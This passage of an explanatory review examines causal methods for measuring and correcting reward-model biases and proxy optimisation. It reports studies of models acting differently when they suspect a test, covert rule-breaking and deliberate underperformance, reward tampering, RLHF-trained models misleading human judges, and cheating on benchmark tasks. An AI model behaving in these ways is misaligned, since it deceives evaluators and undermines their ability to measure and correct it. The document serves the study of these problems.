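The last two terms in the second line cancel on average if the rewriter's side effects are the same in both directions. They don't cancel in the first line, because the original still has its typos.

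The proof assumes that a rewrite's side effects don't depend on its direction and don't change the attribute's effect on the reward. Suppose length adds a point to well-spelled answers and nothing to misspelled ones, and half of the answers are misspelled. The average effect of length is then half a point, but double rewriting would give a full point because it compares only well-spelled versions. Reber and colleagues present the assumptions as sufficient conditions, to show that the method can work at all.

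They first tested the double-rewrite method on a case where they knew the answer. As they misspelled more words in the reviews that began with a vowel, the naive and single-rewrite estimates fell further below zero, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero. This test favours the method, since GPT-4o corrects typos whichever way it rewrites. A second test replaced the reward model with a sentiment classifier, because length can reasonably be expected to have little effect on its score. When they selected reviews so that the positive ones were also long, the naive estimate changed a lot, the single-rewrite estimate drifted slightly negative, and the double-rewrite estimate barely moved.

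Reber and colleagues also print excerpts and rewards for eight randomly chosen answers from an online question forum, with length as the attribute. The average effect of being longer on the reward for these answers is about 0.019 with a single rewrite and 0.002 with a double rewrite. Most of the rewards lie between 0.08 and 0.17. Eight answers are far too few for an estimate, but they show how large the correction from the second rewrite can be.

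On several leading reward models, the naive method gave much larger estimates than RATE for the effects of length, complexity and helpfulness, and a smaller one for sentiment. Reber and colleagues conclude that much of the reported length bias may come from the naive method. One of the models was designed to reduce the length bias of another. They estimate that it improved less than it first appeared to and may have started to penalise complexity.

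### Length, format and agreement with the user

Length bias persists under better measurement. In *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) used a RATE-style rewriting prompt to lengthen answers, then shortened the lengthened versions, so both texts in each pair came from a rewriter. On helpfulness questions, an ordinary reward model gave the shorter version the higher reward in only 24.6% of pairs, compared with about half for a model unaffected by length.

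The two findings are compatible. RATE estimates the size of the effect, while Lu and colleagues counted how often the longer version won. Even a tiny bonus for length would decide every pair whose content is equal. Lu and colleagues also made the answers much longer and tested a different reward model. A small but consistent bonus still matters when a team picks the highest-scoring of many similar answers.

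Language models that act as judges also seem to favour length. AlpacaEval 2 is a benchmark on which a language model compares a system's answers with GPT-4's. When Liu and colleagues used an ordinary reward model to choose the best of 64 answers, the chosen answers won 57.6% of these comparisons. The win rate fell to 40.5% on the benchmark's length-controlled version, which uses a regression to remove the part of the result that length predicts. With a reward model trained to ignore length and format, the chosen answers were about 40% shorter, and the two win rates were nearly equal at 63.0% and 62.8%. The regression adjusts for a correlation, so it also removed credit for any useful content in the extra length.

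The evidence on format comes from edits that keep the meaning. The benchmark RewardBench gives a reward model pairs of answers, one better than the other, and measures how often it ranks them correctly. A variant, reWordBench, paraphrases the texts or adds irrelevant material such as code and comments. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) reports that an ordinary reward model scored 80.6% on RewardBench and 60.0% on a reconstruction of reWordBench. The paper's own model, trained to resist such changes, scored 85.2% and 67.9%, so it was still far from invariant to them.

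A stock phrase can have a similar effect. In *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) added "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of the preferred answers and 20% of the rejected ones in a training set. They also added it to 30% of the test answers, whether preferred or rejected. An ordinary reward model ranked 59.2% of the test pairs correctly, compared with 70.6% when neither set contained the phrase.

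Yang and colleagues call this a test of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users instead of giving them reliable answers, but the phrase doesn't express agreement with the user. A team could vary agreement by keeping the answer fixed and editing the question. For example, a user asks for 17 × 6 and adds either "I think it's 102" or "I think it's 112". The answer "102" is correct in both cases, so it should get the same score, even though it agrees with the user only in the first. Keeping the answer fixed also avoids the rewriter's side effects.

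### Four causal graphs for the same problem

Several groups have tried to build the desired invariance into the reward model, each starting from a causal graph. Their methods are RRM (Liu and colleagues), Crome (Srivastava and colleagues), CARP (Lu and colleagues) and CausalRM (Yang and colleagues). The last column of the table gives accuracy in ranking pairs of answers, on RewardBench for the first three and on dialogue pairs for CausalRM.

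| Method | Arrow it acts on | How | Ordinary model → new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| RRM | Cuts the arrow from context-free artefacts to preference | Adds training pairs with answers taken from other prompts | 80.6% → 84.2% |
| Crome | Strengthens the arrow from causal attributes to reward and weakens the one from spurious attributes | Adds improved and degraded answers, and ties | 81.2% → 87.8% |
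| CARP | Strengthens the arrow from the prompt's intent to reward | Adds a term to the loss | 83.2% → 86.8% |
| CausalRM | Cuts the arrow from non-causal factors to reward | Splits the model's internal representation in two | 70.6% → 72.3% |

In RRM's graph, a contextual signal depends on the prompt and both answers, an artefact such as length or bold type depends only on the answers, and both may affect the raters' preference. Liu and colleagues try to cut the arrow from artefact to preference by adding training pairs that include answers to other prompts. In these pairs, an answer written for the prompt is labelled better than one written for a different prompt, and two answers written for other prompts are labelled a tie. A long answer that won on its own prompt can now lose or tie on another, so length predicts the label less well.

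Liu and colleagues claim to prove that training on these pairs eliminates the arrow, but it seems only to weaken it. After filtering, they had 2.4 million training pairs, including the original 700,000. Even if length gave no advantage in the new pairs, the longer answer would still be the preferred one in about 53% of all pairs.

In Crome's causal graph, Srivastava and colleagues divide an answer's attributes into causal ones, such as factual accuracy, and spurious ones, and assume that true quality depends only on the question and the causal attributes. A language model lists the causal attributes for a question and rewrites answers to make one of them better or worse, which teaches the reward model to respond to those attributes. To teach it to ignore spurious attributes, they place two answers under an unrelated question and label them a tie. The loss for a tie is smallest when both answers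 get the same reward. The main attraction of both Crome and RRM is that nobody has to name the spurious attributes in advance.

However, ties between irrelevant answers can't guarantee invariance among relevant ones. Suppose a reward model computes relevance × (correctness + 0.5 × length). When the question is unrelated to both answers, relevance is zero, so both score zero and the model satisfies every tie. The model still rewards length when the answers are relevant to the question.

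In CARP's graph, the prompt contains an intent, and the intent and an independent artefact produce the answer. Lu and colleagues train a decoder to reconstruct a numerical representation of the prompt from the answer, and treat a small reconstruction error as a sign that the answer addresses the intent. While training the reward model, they add k times the difference in error between the preferred and rejected answers to the difference in reward. The sum has to predict the raters' choices, so the reward model learns the ordinary reward minus k times the error.

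The decoder's error was lower for the original answer than for a longer or more sycophantic rewrite in 87.7% of 300 test pairs, which supports using it to counter the influence of style. It was lower for the answer that raters preferred than for the one they rejected in only 48.7%, which is about chance. Lu and colleagues read this as a sign that the error carries information the preference labels lack. But their argument that CARP strengthens the arrow from intent to reward assumes that preferred answers usually capture the intent better. Perhaps both answers in most pairs were on topic, leaving the decoder little to distinguish.

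In CausalRM's graph, the prompt and answer together produce causal and non-causal factors, and in an ordinary model both affect the reward. Yang and colleagues split the model's internal representation into a causal part and a non-causal part, and compute the reward from the causal part alone. A second component predicts the raters' choices from the non-causal part, and training adjusts the representation to make those predictions fail. Another component reconstructs the original representation from both parts, so that neither ends up empty.

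This procedure does not identify which features are spurious. If raters systematically preferred long answers, length would help predict their choices, and training would tend to keep it in the "causal" part. In the test with the planted phrase, accuracy fell by 11.4 points for the ordinary reward model, 4.0 for InfoRM and 1.7 for CausalRM. InfoRM, an earlier method, compresses the representation without splitting it, so compression may account for much of CausalRM's robustness.

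### Whether a better benchmark score supports the graph

The four graphs encode different causal assumptions. In CARP's graph, the artefact is independent of the prompt. If length is an artefact, this implies that prompts don't affect length, which is false for ordinary questions because a request for an essay gets a longer response than a sum does. CausalRM's graph allows non-causal factors to depend on the prompt. Crome's graph allows causal and spurious attributes to affect each other, as when making an explanation clearer also makes it longer, but its theorem assumes that causal attributes don't affect spurious ones.

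Fokoué draws another graph, in which surface features mediate between the answer and the estimated reward. Read literally, the graph has no path from the answer to the true preference, so changing the answer could not affect that preference. Yet Fokoué's proposed remedy estimates the effect of the answer's quality on it.

All four methods still improved average accuracy, so an improvement can't show that the graph behind it is right. Extra data or a stronger constraint on the model can raise accuracy for reasons unrelated to the graph. RRM is the clearest example because two other groups reran it on the same base model, Gemma-2-9B, with different data. The figures are RewardBench accuracies in percent, first for the ordinary reward model and then for RRM.

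| Who ran RRM | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 78.5 → 83.9 | 94.6 → 90.6 |
| Lu and colleagues | 89.7 → 81.0 | 82.9 → 91.4 |
| Srivastava and colleagues | 77.5 → 74.7 | 85.9 → 87.3 |

Liu and colleagues explained their loss in reasoning by saying that context-free artefacts probably matter less in mathematics and code. In the other two runs, reasoning improved and safety got worse. Lu and colleagues also had to adapt the method to a reward model that doesn't handle ties naturally. All three cases used the same causal graph, so the differences must come from the data and the training.

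In Crome's ablations, too, the best design depended on the benchmark. Ties under unrelated questions gave the best average on RewardBench. On reWordBench, the best variant used ties between a preferred answer and a rejected answer that a language model had rewritten to match the preferred answer's content.

Edits can test part of a graph directly. If a method is supposed to cut the arrow from length to reward, a team can lengthen answers, shorten them again and compare the rewards. CARP does well on this test, giving the shorter version the higher reward in 48.0% of pairs, while the ordinary model did so in 24.6%. Yang and colleagues instead grouped existing answers by length and found that CausalRM's average reward hardly varied between groups. They used only preferred answers to mathematics problems, which holds quality roughly constant, but they did not edit the length of any answer. The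 steady average could therefore result from two effects that cancel, such as a bonus for length and a penalty for the harder problems that need longer solutions.

None of this tests the other claim in each graph, that length has no effect on true quality. To test that claim, a team would have to show people the edited pairs or find out which version helped someone finish a task.

### When the model believes it is being tested

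An AI model's belief that it is being tested can also be a cause of its safety score, because the model may behave better when it holds that belief. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model breaks a rule in 20% of the situations it believes are real and 2% of those it believes are tests. If it suspects a test in 30% of an evaluation's scenarios, it breaks the rule in 14.6% of all the scenarios. New training then makes it suspect a test in 80% of the scenarios and changes nothing else. The measured rate drops to 5.6%, which looks like a large improvement, but in real use, where the model rarely suspects a test, it still breaks the rule almost 20% of the time.

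To measure how a model's belief that it is being tested affects its behavior, a researcher has to change that belief while keeping the scenario the same. Naively comparing runs in which the model mentions a test with runs in which it doesn't could mix the effect of the belief with that of the scenario, because artificial scenarios may both make the model suspect a test and give it less temptation to misbehave.

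Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, and OpenAI varied one cause of a score in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (September 2025). They measured covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules or deliberately doing badly on a test. Training OpenAI's model o3 to reason about written principles against such behaviour reduced its rate of covert actions from 13% to 0.4% across 26 evaluations. But the models often mentioned in their written reasoning that they might be in a test. When the researchers altered the reasoning to show more awareness of this, the models took fewer covert actions, and when they altered it to show less, the models took more. The researchers therefore could not rule out that awareness explained part of the reduction.

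The size of the reduction gives some indication of how large that part could be. If training changed only the belief, the rate could not fall below the original model's rate when it is convinced it is being tested. That rate is 2% in the invented example, so a result of 0.4% would require a real change in behaviour as well. A team can estimate this lower limit by making the original model as certain as possible that it is in a test.

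Altering the written reasoning is an imperfect way to intervene on a model's belief, since the text is only an indicator of what drives its behaviour. Later work intervenes on the model's internal activity instead. Hua and colleagues, in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed* (2025), trained a model to add type-hint annotations to its Python code when it thought it was being evaluated. Adding a suitable vector to its activations made it write code as it would in ordinary use, even when the prompt contained a clear sign of a test. As with the misspelled film reviews, the researchers knew the right result because they had created the behaviour themselves. They would have no such answer to check against in a model that had learned to recognise tests on its own.

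### What else an edit changes

Some edits change the target unintentionally. In one example from Reber and colleagues, the rewrite was meant to change only the sentiment of an answer about what a criminal justice degree enables people to do. The negative version described what the degree does not enable them to do, and the reward fell from 0.107 to 0.039. Rewriting it back raised the reward to 0.109. Double rewriting would count the difference between the two rewrites as an effect of sentiment, although the edit had also reversed the answer's factual content. In another example, the original answer asked for clarification, and the "positive" rewrite answered the question instead.

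Both examples violate the assumption that the edit changes only the attribute, apart from side effects that cancel out. Reber and colleagues check rewrites by reading them and avoid datasets in which the attribute often makes no sense, but they acknowledge that judging a rewrite's quality is subjective. A team could also have experts label the target before and after the edit. If padding lowers correctness in 5% of answers, then under the invented equation this alone lowers the average score by 0.2 points, and the team can adjust for it.

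The case is harder when the attribute is part of the target. A longer answer may contain a check that catches a mistake, or an example that a beginner needs but an expert would skip, so a positive effect of length on the score isn't necessarily a bias. Staying on topic raises the same difficulty for safety. CARP rewards answers that address the prompt's intent, but a good reply to a harmful request refuses it. On RewardBench's safety questions, CARP scored 88.2%, slightly below the ordinary model's 89.7%. Lu and colleagues had already switched off their extra term for the most extreme pairs to limit this problem.

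So whether an attribute is spurious depends on the question. Bullet points may improve a recipe but spoil a letter of condolence. A team that trains its judge to ignore format everywhere would remove the bias, but would also make the judge ignore a real cause of quality. It can instead run the edits separately for each kind of request and compare the judge's preferences with those of people who read the same two versions. If both prefer the longer version, the team can't tell from the edit alone whether they share a bias or have both noticed something useful.

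Knowing an attribute's effect on the score also isn't enough to predict how much a model will change once developers train it on that score. Reber and colleagues leave open how a reward model's sensitivity to an attribute affects the behaviour of a language model aligned with it. That depends partly on how easily training can change the attribute, as in the earlier example where style was easy to change and correctness was hard.

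## Optimisation experiments: training on the proxy and measuring the target

An optimisation experiment trains a policy on a proxy, or uses the proxy to select answers, and measures the target during the process. Editing single answers shows which attributes raise the score, but training also shows which of those attributes the policy learns to change and how those changes affect the target. A team can predict part of the result by drawing a causal graph of what the policy can influence.

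### What an optimiser can influence

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses causal influence diagrams for this, which are causal graphs with three kinds of node. Square decision nodes represent what the system chooses, diamond-shaped utility nodes represent what it optimises, and round chance nodes represent everything else. An arrow from a node into a decision node means that the system has access to the first node's value when it decides.

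Everitt and colleagues ask when an optimal system would use its decision to control some variable X. They prove that a diagram with one decision allows such an incentive exactly when a directed path runs from the decision through X to a utility node, meaning that the system can influence X and X can affect the reward. In their example, a recommender chooses posts to get clicks. The posts influence the user's opinions, which influence the clicks, so the recommender may have an incentive to change those opinions. It has no incentive to control the opinions the user held beforehand, which also affect clicks, because no path leads from the decision to them. The designers could remove the path through changed opinions by instead rewarding the clicks predicted by a separate model of the user's original preferences. This works only if the predictions don't already include the effect of earlier posts.

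Suppose half of a coding assistant's reward depends on whether its code is correct and half on a rater's belief that it is. The decision D is the answer, T is correctness, B is the rater's belief and R is the reward. Correctness affects the reward directly (T → R) and through the belief (T → B → R). The answer also affects the belief independently of correctness, for example through a confident explanation (D → B). Both T and B are on a path from D to R, so the assistant may have an incentive to control either.

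In an invented example, the assistant is correct 60% of the time. Raters believe 90% of its correct answers and 30% of its wrong ones, or 66% overall. The reward gives equal weight to the raters' belief and the true outcome, so it averages 0.63. Training then makes the explanations more persuasive but lowers correctness to 55%. Raters now believe 95% of correct answers and 80% of wrong ones, and the average reward rises to about 0.72. The true outcome would need more than about 82% of the weight for this change to lower the average reward.

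Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their method of analysing incentives with causal diagrams doesn't compare the strength of incentives and requires the causal relationships to be known. The method can rule an incentive out, but a path in the diagram only shows that one is possible.

The condition also doesn't distinguish good influence from bad. If the developers hide the explanation and show the rater only test results, they remove the arrow D → B. The path D → T → B → R still goes through the rater's belief, but the assistant can now raise that belief only by writing better code. A team therefore has to check each path into the belief. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) finds that a formal definition of intention shares these graphical criteria, so the same problem arises when we ask what the assistant intends.

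*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) models a reward that depends on an observation the agent can alter. In its toy world, an agent earns reward for the diamonds it sees in a goal area and can attach fake diamonds to its own camera. If the agent also uses the camera to find its way, it loses information by attaching the fakes, which partly discourages the tampering. An assistant that misleads a rater loses no such information, because it doesn't rely on the rater's belief to write its answers.

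### Improvement and gaming

People also adapt to the scores used to judge them, which researchers study as strategic classification. In an example from *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2019), a company screens software engineers partly by their contributions to open-source projects, so applicants contribute more. If contributing builds skill, they become better engineers, but if skill leads people to contribute but not the reverse, the extra contributions raise their scores without improving their skill.

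Miller and colleagues define improvement as the change in the target's average after everyone has adapted to the classifier. They say a classifier incentivises improvement if this change is positive and gaming if it is not. They prove that anyone who can reliably design classifiers that incentivise improvement can also work out the direction of causal arrows.

The proof uses a hypothetical procedure that takes data on the variables and the cost of changing each one, and always either returns a classifier that produces improvement or reports that none exists. To find the direction of an arrow between two variables V and W, one can make V free to change and everything else prohibitively expensive, then ask the procedure for a classifier that improves W. V causes W if the procedure finds one, and W causes V if it reports that none exists. Doing this once for each arrow gives every direction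 in the graph. The proof relies on the assumption that for each arrow, some change to the cause raises the average of the effect.

Observational data generally don't determine the direction of arrows, so the procedure must get causal knowledge from another source. Miller and colleagues stress that designing good incentives is still possible. A developer who trains on a score and then measures the target runs the kind of experiment that can supply this knowledge.

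It isn't enough to check whether the classifier uses causes of the target. In another of their examples, X raises the target Y, Y raises Z, and the classifier looks only at Z. We can think of X as study, Y as skill and Z as a test result. People can change X by x and Z by z directly, and choose the changes that maximise their gain in score minus a cost. Suppose the cost is

½(1.25x² − 1.5xz + 1.25z²)

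Because of the middle term, changing both together takes less effort than changing them separately, perhaps because study makes test preparation easier. People then raise study by 0.75 and the test result by 1.25, and skill rises by 0.75. If the middle term has a plus sign instead, preparation and study make each other harder, and skill falls by 0.75. The causal graph and the classifier are the same in both cases.

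The example also shows a limitation of having only two labels. In the favourable case the test result rises by 1.25 and skill by 0.75, so some of the gain is still test preparation. A developer needs both figures to judge how far to trust the new scores. *Causal Strategic Classification* (2023) proposes a learning algorithm for this setting, where people's changes to their features also change their true outcomes.

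### The dog and the barometer

A learning algorithm can make a causal mistake even if its designer has rewarded the right thing. Ashton tested this with a dog that wants to dress for the weather on its walk. Air pressure determines both the current barometer reading and the weather in the next period, so the graph has an arrow from pressure to each. The dog can see the barometer and the current weather, and it can press a button that sets the next reading to high. The button has an arrow only to the reading.

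In each period the dog waits, presses the button, leaves with a coat or leaves without one. Waiting and pressing cost 1 point each. Leaving ends the episode, with these rewards:

| | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| Coat | 4 | −8 |
| No coat | −8 | 8 |

The barometer matches the pressure 90% of the time, and the weather follows the pressure 90% of the time. In the first experiment, pressure is equally likely to be high or low in each period.

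Given these numbers, the chance of sun after a genuine high reading is 0.82, and leaving without a coat then earns 5.12 on average. After a press, the reading is uninformative, so leaving without a coat earns zero on average. A dog that waits for a genuine high reading earns 4.12 per episode, while one that presses whenever the reading is low earns 2.06. The dog that presses would earn more, 3.48, if it left at once and dressed according to the barometer.

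Ashton trained two standard algorithms, DQN and A2C, ten times each in every condition. DQN estimates the value of each action in each situation from a memory of past experiences, while A2C learns only from experience gathered with its current strategy. The table gives average rewards.

| | Pressure visible | Pressure hidden | Pressure hidden and persistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 5.39 | 2.05 (pressed the button in 10 of 10 runs) | 0.87 (10 of 10) |
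| A2C | 4.80 | 4.15 (0 of 10) | 3.58 (0 of 10) |

When the dog could see the pressure, DQN found the best strategy every time, while A2C sometimes learned a worse one, dressing according to the barometer. When the pressure was hidden, DQN learned in every run to press the button after a low reading and leave without a coat. In the last column, pressure stayed the same from one period to the next with probability 0.75. This made pressing even worse, because a low reading meant the pressure was probably still low when the dog left.

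Ashton hypothesises that the cause is DQN mixing experiences in its memory. The dog doesn't observe its own previous action, so a high reading looks the same whether or not the dog caused it. The good outcomes after genuine readings then make pressing look valuable.

If the memory simply averages all high readings, a rough calculation from Ashton's numbers suggests that pressing looks better than wearing a coat only when fewer than about 42% of those readings came from presses. A dog that acts at random produces 40%, but one that always presses after a low reading produces 50%, so its own experience should teach it to stop. The explanation therefore seems to work only if DQN keeps a good deal of experience from its early, more random behaviour, or makes some further error in its estimates. Clearing old memories would test this. Letting the dog observe its previous action might fix the problem,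 as Ashton suggests for previous states and actions generally.

Here the reward depends on the actual weather and the dog's clothing, so the designer has not used a bad proxy. The barometer affects the reward only through the dog's later decisions. Everitt and colleagues point out in their work on reward tampering that an agent's only reason to influence such a variable is to make it more informative, and pressing the button makes the barometer less informative. An influence diagram would therefore correctly show no incentive to press. DQN pressed because it hadn't found the optimal strategy, and a diagram of incentives can't predict such mistakes.

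### Optimising against a gold reward model

For language models, the main obstacle to these experiments is the cost of measuring the target at every stage. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this by using a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of human raters. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the higher-scoring answer in each pair as preferred. Gao et al. trained smaller proxy reward models on most of these labels, then optimised answers from GPT-3-series models against a proxy and recorded both the proxy and gold scores.

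They used two methods. Best-of-n generates n answers and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest, and reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. To measure how far each method moved the policy, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. It is zero if the two are identical. For best-of-n it depends only on n:

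KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

This gives about 1.8 for 16 answers and 10 for 60,000. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, and the gold score starts at zero, the gold scores followed these formulas:

best-of-n: gold = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold = d(α − β log d)

Here α and β depend on the proxy reward model. In both cases the gold score rises and then falls, while the proxy score keeps rising. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, best-of-n reaches its highest gold score of 1.25 at about 1,400 answers. Sixteen answers already give 0.99, so the further sampling adds only 0.26. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then confirmed that it also predicted results up to n = 60,000.

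Larger proxy models and more data led to higher gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were barely better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but the gap between its proxy and gold scores was about the same. A penalty on KL divergence had the same effect as stopping earlier, although Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their training settings.

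The curves alone don't show why the gold score falls. Gao and colleagues attribute part of the shortfall to noise, which reduces α. They attribute most of the later decline, represented by β, to answers outside the range of the proxy's training data. They expect a wrong causal arrow to look much like noise. For example, a proxy might reward length when informativeness is what makes answers both longer and better.

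But a wrong arrow can also make the target fall, as in the earlier example where training added style and reduced correctness. So under reinforcement learning, a falling gold score could come from either problem. Best-of-n is more informative because it only selects among answers that the original policy would write. If its gold score falls, the answers with the highest proxy scores must be worse on average than those with somewhat lower ones. That suggests either that ordinary validation samples hardly cover this range of scores or that the error is heavy-tailed.

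The distinction affects the remedy. Developers often collect new labels during training and fit a new reward model to them. Under the simplifying assumptions that α and β stay the same and that distances add up, Gao and colleagues calculate that k rounds would raise the final gold score by

βd log k

This reduces the loss from unfamiliar answers but doesn't change α. In practice, new labels from a better source could also correct a wrong arrow, but more labels from raters who reward length would only teach the new model the same preference.

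Later work finds similar curves for direct alignment algorithms, which train the policy on preference pairs in a single step, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits these algorithms' results when GPT-4's preferences replace the gold score. A correction for length did not prevent the decline and may have made it worse. A quadratic curve in d fitted about equally well, so the fit is weak evidence for the reinforcement-learning formula.

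### How much the preference data can support

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, ask how the possible gain depends on the number of comparisons, M, as well as on the KL divergence, K. They find that it grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

The reason is easiest to see in their simplified model, where each answer has an independent, normally distributed true reward. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers and give no information about the rest, so a policy can do no better than choose the best answer that appeared in a comparison. If all the compared answers are relevant to the prompt, the policy's average gain is at most √(2 log(1 + 2M)) standard deviations, which is 3.9 for 1,000 comparisons and only 5.4 for a million. With 1,000 comparisons, increasing the KL divergence above about 7.6 cannot raise this limit.

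Aouad and colleagues tested the law with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxy models of 0.6 to 4 billion. They generated 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts and made as many as 300,000 comparisons. They report that the law explains 97% to 99% of the variation, with both noisy and noiseless labels and for more than one optimisation method.

This kind of limit exists because the comparisons cover only some of the possible answers, so it can occur even when every arrow is correct and the labels have no noise. The independence assumption is stricter than is realistic, since a reward model that has learned what a correct proof looks like can apply that knowledge to proofs it has never seen. The simplified model also gives only a ceiling on the gain, and doesn't show that the target must fall once the policy reaches that ceiling.

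### When raters approve of wrong answers

Neither gold-model experiment can detect a mismatch between human judgement and the target, because the gold model's score is the target by definition. Gao and colleagues mention a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. More labels of the same kind would have kept rewarding the appearance of grasping.

Wen and colleagues (2024) tested this with human judges in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. The judges had a few minutes to decide whether answers to reading-comprehension questions and programming problems were correct, and the researchers compared the judges' verdicts with reliable labels. Training with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) made the answers more convincing but not more often correct. The share of wrong answers that the judges accepted rose by about 24 percentage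 points for reading comprehension and 18 for programming.

Random rater error can't easily explain this, because it would have affected the answers before training too. Looking only at wrong answers keeps correctness fixed, so something else about the answers must have changed what people believed. This fits the arrow D → B in the diagram of the assistant and its rater. However, the trained model may have made its mistakes on different questions, where errors are harder to spot, so the comparison is not quite a controlled edit. Showing people a plain and a persuasive version of the same wrong answer would isolate the effect of D on B.

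Whether the effect persists depends partly on the raters. A rater with an hour and a working test environment relies less on the explanation than one with five minutes. In the diagram, better checking strengthens T → B and weakens D → B. A later result with different raters could therefore look much better or worse even with the same training method.

### Training on the appearance of legal expertise

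In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) chose a proxy with no arrow from correctness. They trained Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model, on yes-or-no legal questions. The reward was based on counts of citations, legal terms and words. They measured each count relative to the original model's answers, limited it to three standard deviations, and weighted the three counts 1, 0.7 and 0.3, respectively. A second score, which did not influence training, was 1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for none.

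During training, the proxy reward climbed from about −0.5 to 1.7, while the true reward stayed near zero. The flat true reward understated the harm. On 320 separate test questions, accuracy fell from 50.0% to 7.2%, mainly because the share of answers that ended with a usable "yes" or "no" fell from 90.0% to 10.9%.

The difference arises because missing answers scored zero. Before training, the model was right on 50% of the test questions and wrong on 40%, for a true reward of 0.10. Afterwards it was right on 7.2% and wrong on 3.7%, for a true reward of 0.035. The average hardly moved even though the model had become nearly useless. Measuring the target doesn't protect a team if a missing answer scores no worse than a guess.

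Length appears to have caused most of the damage to correctness. The model could write at most 256 tokens (words or pieces of words) and was instructed to put its answer at the end. The proxy rewarded length up to about 308 words, which would not fit within that limit. Average length rose from 136 tokens near the start to 250 over the second half of training, so many responses were probably cut off before the final answer. Length therefore reduced correctness as Sahoo and Shenk measured it, and a larger limit might remove that effect.

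Sahoo and Shenk also claim to prove that never answering is the best strategy for this proxy. They assume that a model can produce the same citations, legal terms and length whether or not it commits to an answer. But under that assumption, a long text earns the same reward with or without an answer, and more than a short text does. Only the token limit gives the model a reason to leave the answer out. They acknowledge that they can't yet distinguish a learned reluctance to answer from answers that the limit cut off, and suggest evaluating the trained model with a higher token limit.

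When the trained model answered, it was right 65.7% of the time, compared with 55.6% before training. The 65.7% is based on about 35 answers. On a smaller set of questions, accuracy on the questions it answered fell from 54.2% to 20.0%, with only five answers after training. Neither result shows whether the model's legal reasoning changed. The experiment used one model and one random seed.

The correlation between the proxy and the true reward stayed close to zero during training, so even a simple validation study would probably have rejected the proxy. The experiment shows how quickly training can change an attribute that is easy to produce, but it does not show that a proxy with a high correlation would fail in the same way.

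### A score that counts cheating

A benchmark score can also have a second cause that nobody intended, such as cheating. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026 METR's estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was either 11.3 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted runs in which the model cheated. METR did not consider either figure robust.

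In a causal graph, a model's ability to do the task and its ability to exploit the scoring both lead to a recorded success. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes exploiting surface features, such as length, from tampering with the tests, tools or logs that produce a score. Padding an answer uses an existing arrow from length to the judge's score, while rewriting a test changes how the score depends on the work.

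Neither way of counting necessarily measures the ability METR is interested in. Suppose a model solves 40 of 100 tasks honestly, cheats on 50 and fails 10. It scores 90% if cheating counts as success, 40% if it counts as failure, and 80% if we leave out the runs with cheating. If the model could have honestly solved 20 of the 50 tasks it cheated on, its actual ability is 60%. To measure that ability, an evaluator would have to close the loopholes and run the tasks again, an intervention that removes the arrow from cheating to the score and lets the model try the tasks some other way.

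The gap between 11.3 and 270 hours thus reflects how much the score depends on the second path, not statistical error. Running more tasks of the same kind would make both figures more precise but would not close the gap.

### Whether an accurate reward model trains a better policy

Developers often choose a reward model by its accuracy on a benchmark of answer pairs. Gao and colleagues guessed that two reward models with the same validation loss (how badly a model predicts labels it wasn't trained on) would perform equally well under optimisation, whatever their size and amount of training data. They found only weak evidence for this at n = 1,000. Their proxies also learned from the same gold model in the same way, so they probably made similar kinds of error, which reward models from different laboratories may not.

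A hypothetical example shows how the order can reverse. Reward model A ranks 85% of pairs correctly, and its mistakes follow no pattern that a policy could learn. Reward model B ranks every pair correctly unless one answer contains a fabricated citation. It then always prefers that answer, which is always the worse one. If 1% of the original policy's answers contain a fabricated citation, about 2% of pairs are affected, so B is about 98% accurate.

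B is clearly better than A for choosing between two ordinary answers. But if a team uses B to pick the best of 16 answers, about 15% of the sets contain an answer with an invented citation, and B picks that answer every time. If the team trains on B's scores, the policy can learn to put an invented citation in every answer. Training on A could then produce the better policy, even though A makes more than seven times as many mistakes on the benchmark.

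Accuracy can also understate an improvement. In the earlier length-bias experiments by Liu and colleagues, a small gain in the reward model's benchmark accuracy came with a much larger gain in win rate when the model selected the best of 64 answers. A small set of errors had a large effect because selection repeatedly favoured the answers that triggered them.

A reward model benchmark takes its answer pairs from particular policies, so each error affects accuracy in proportion to how often those policies produce the answers that cause it. Training changes how often those answers appear. A benchmark would better predict the trained policy's performance if it included answers from policies already optimised against the reward model, labelled by experts who had enough time to check the answers.

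## Randomised trials: whether a treatment that moves the proxy moves the target

Optimisation experiments measure how training changes a system's answers. The target is often a later effect of those answers, such as whether a patient survives or whether a programmer who uses the system finishes sooner. Medical researchers have spent decades using randomised trials to compare outcomes like these with cheaper proxies, and they have documented some serious failures of the proxies.

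### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

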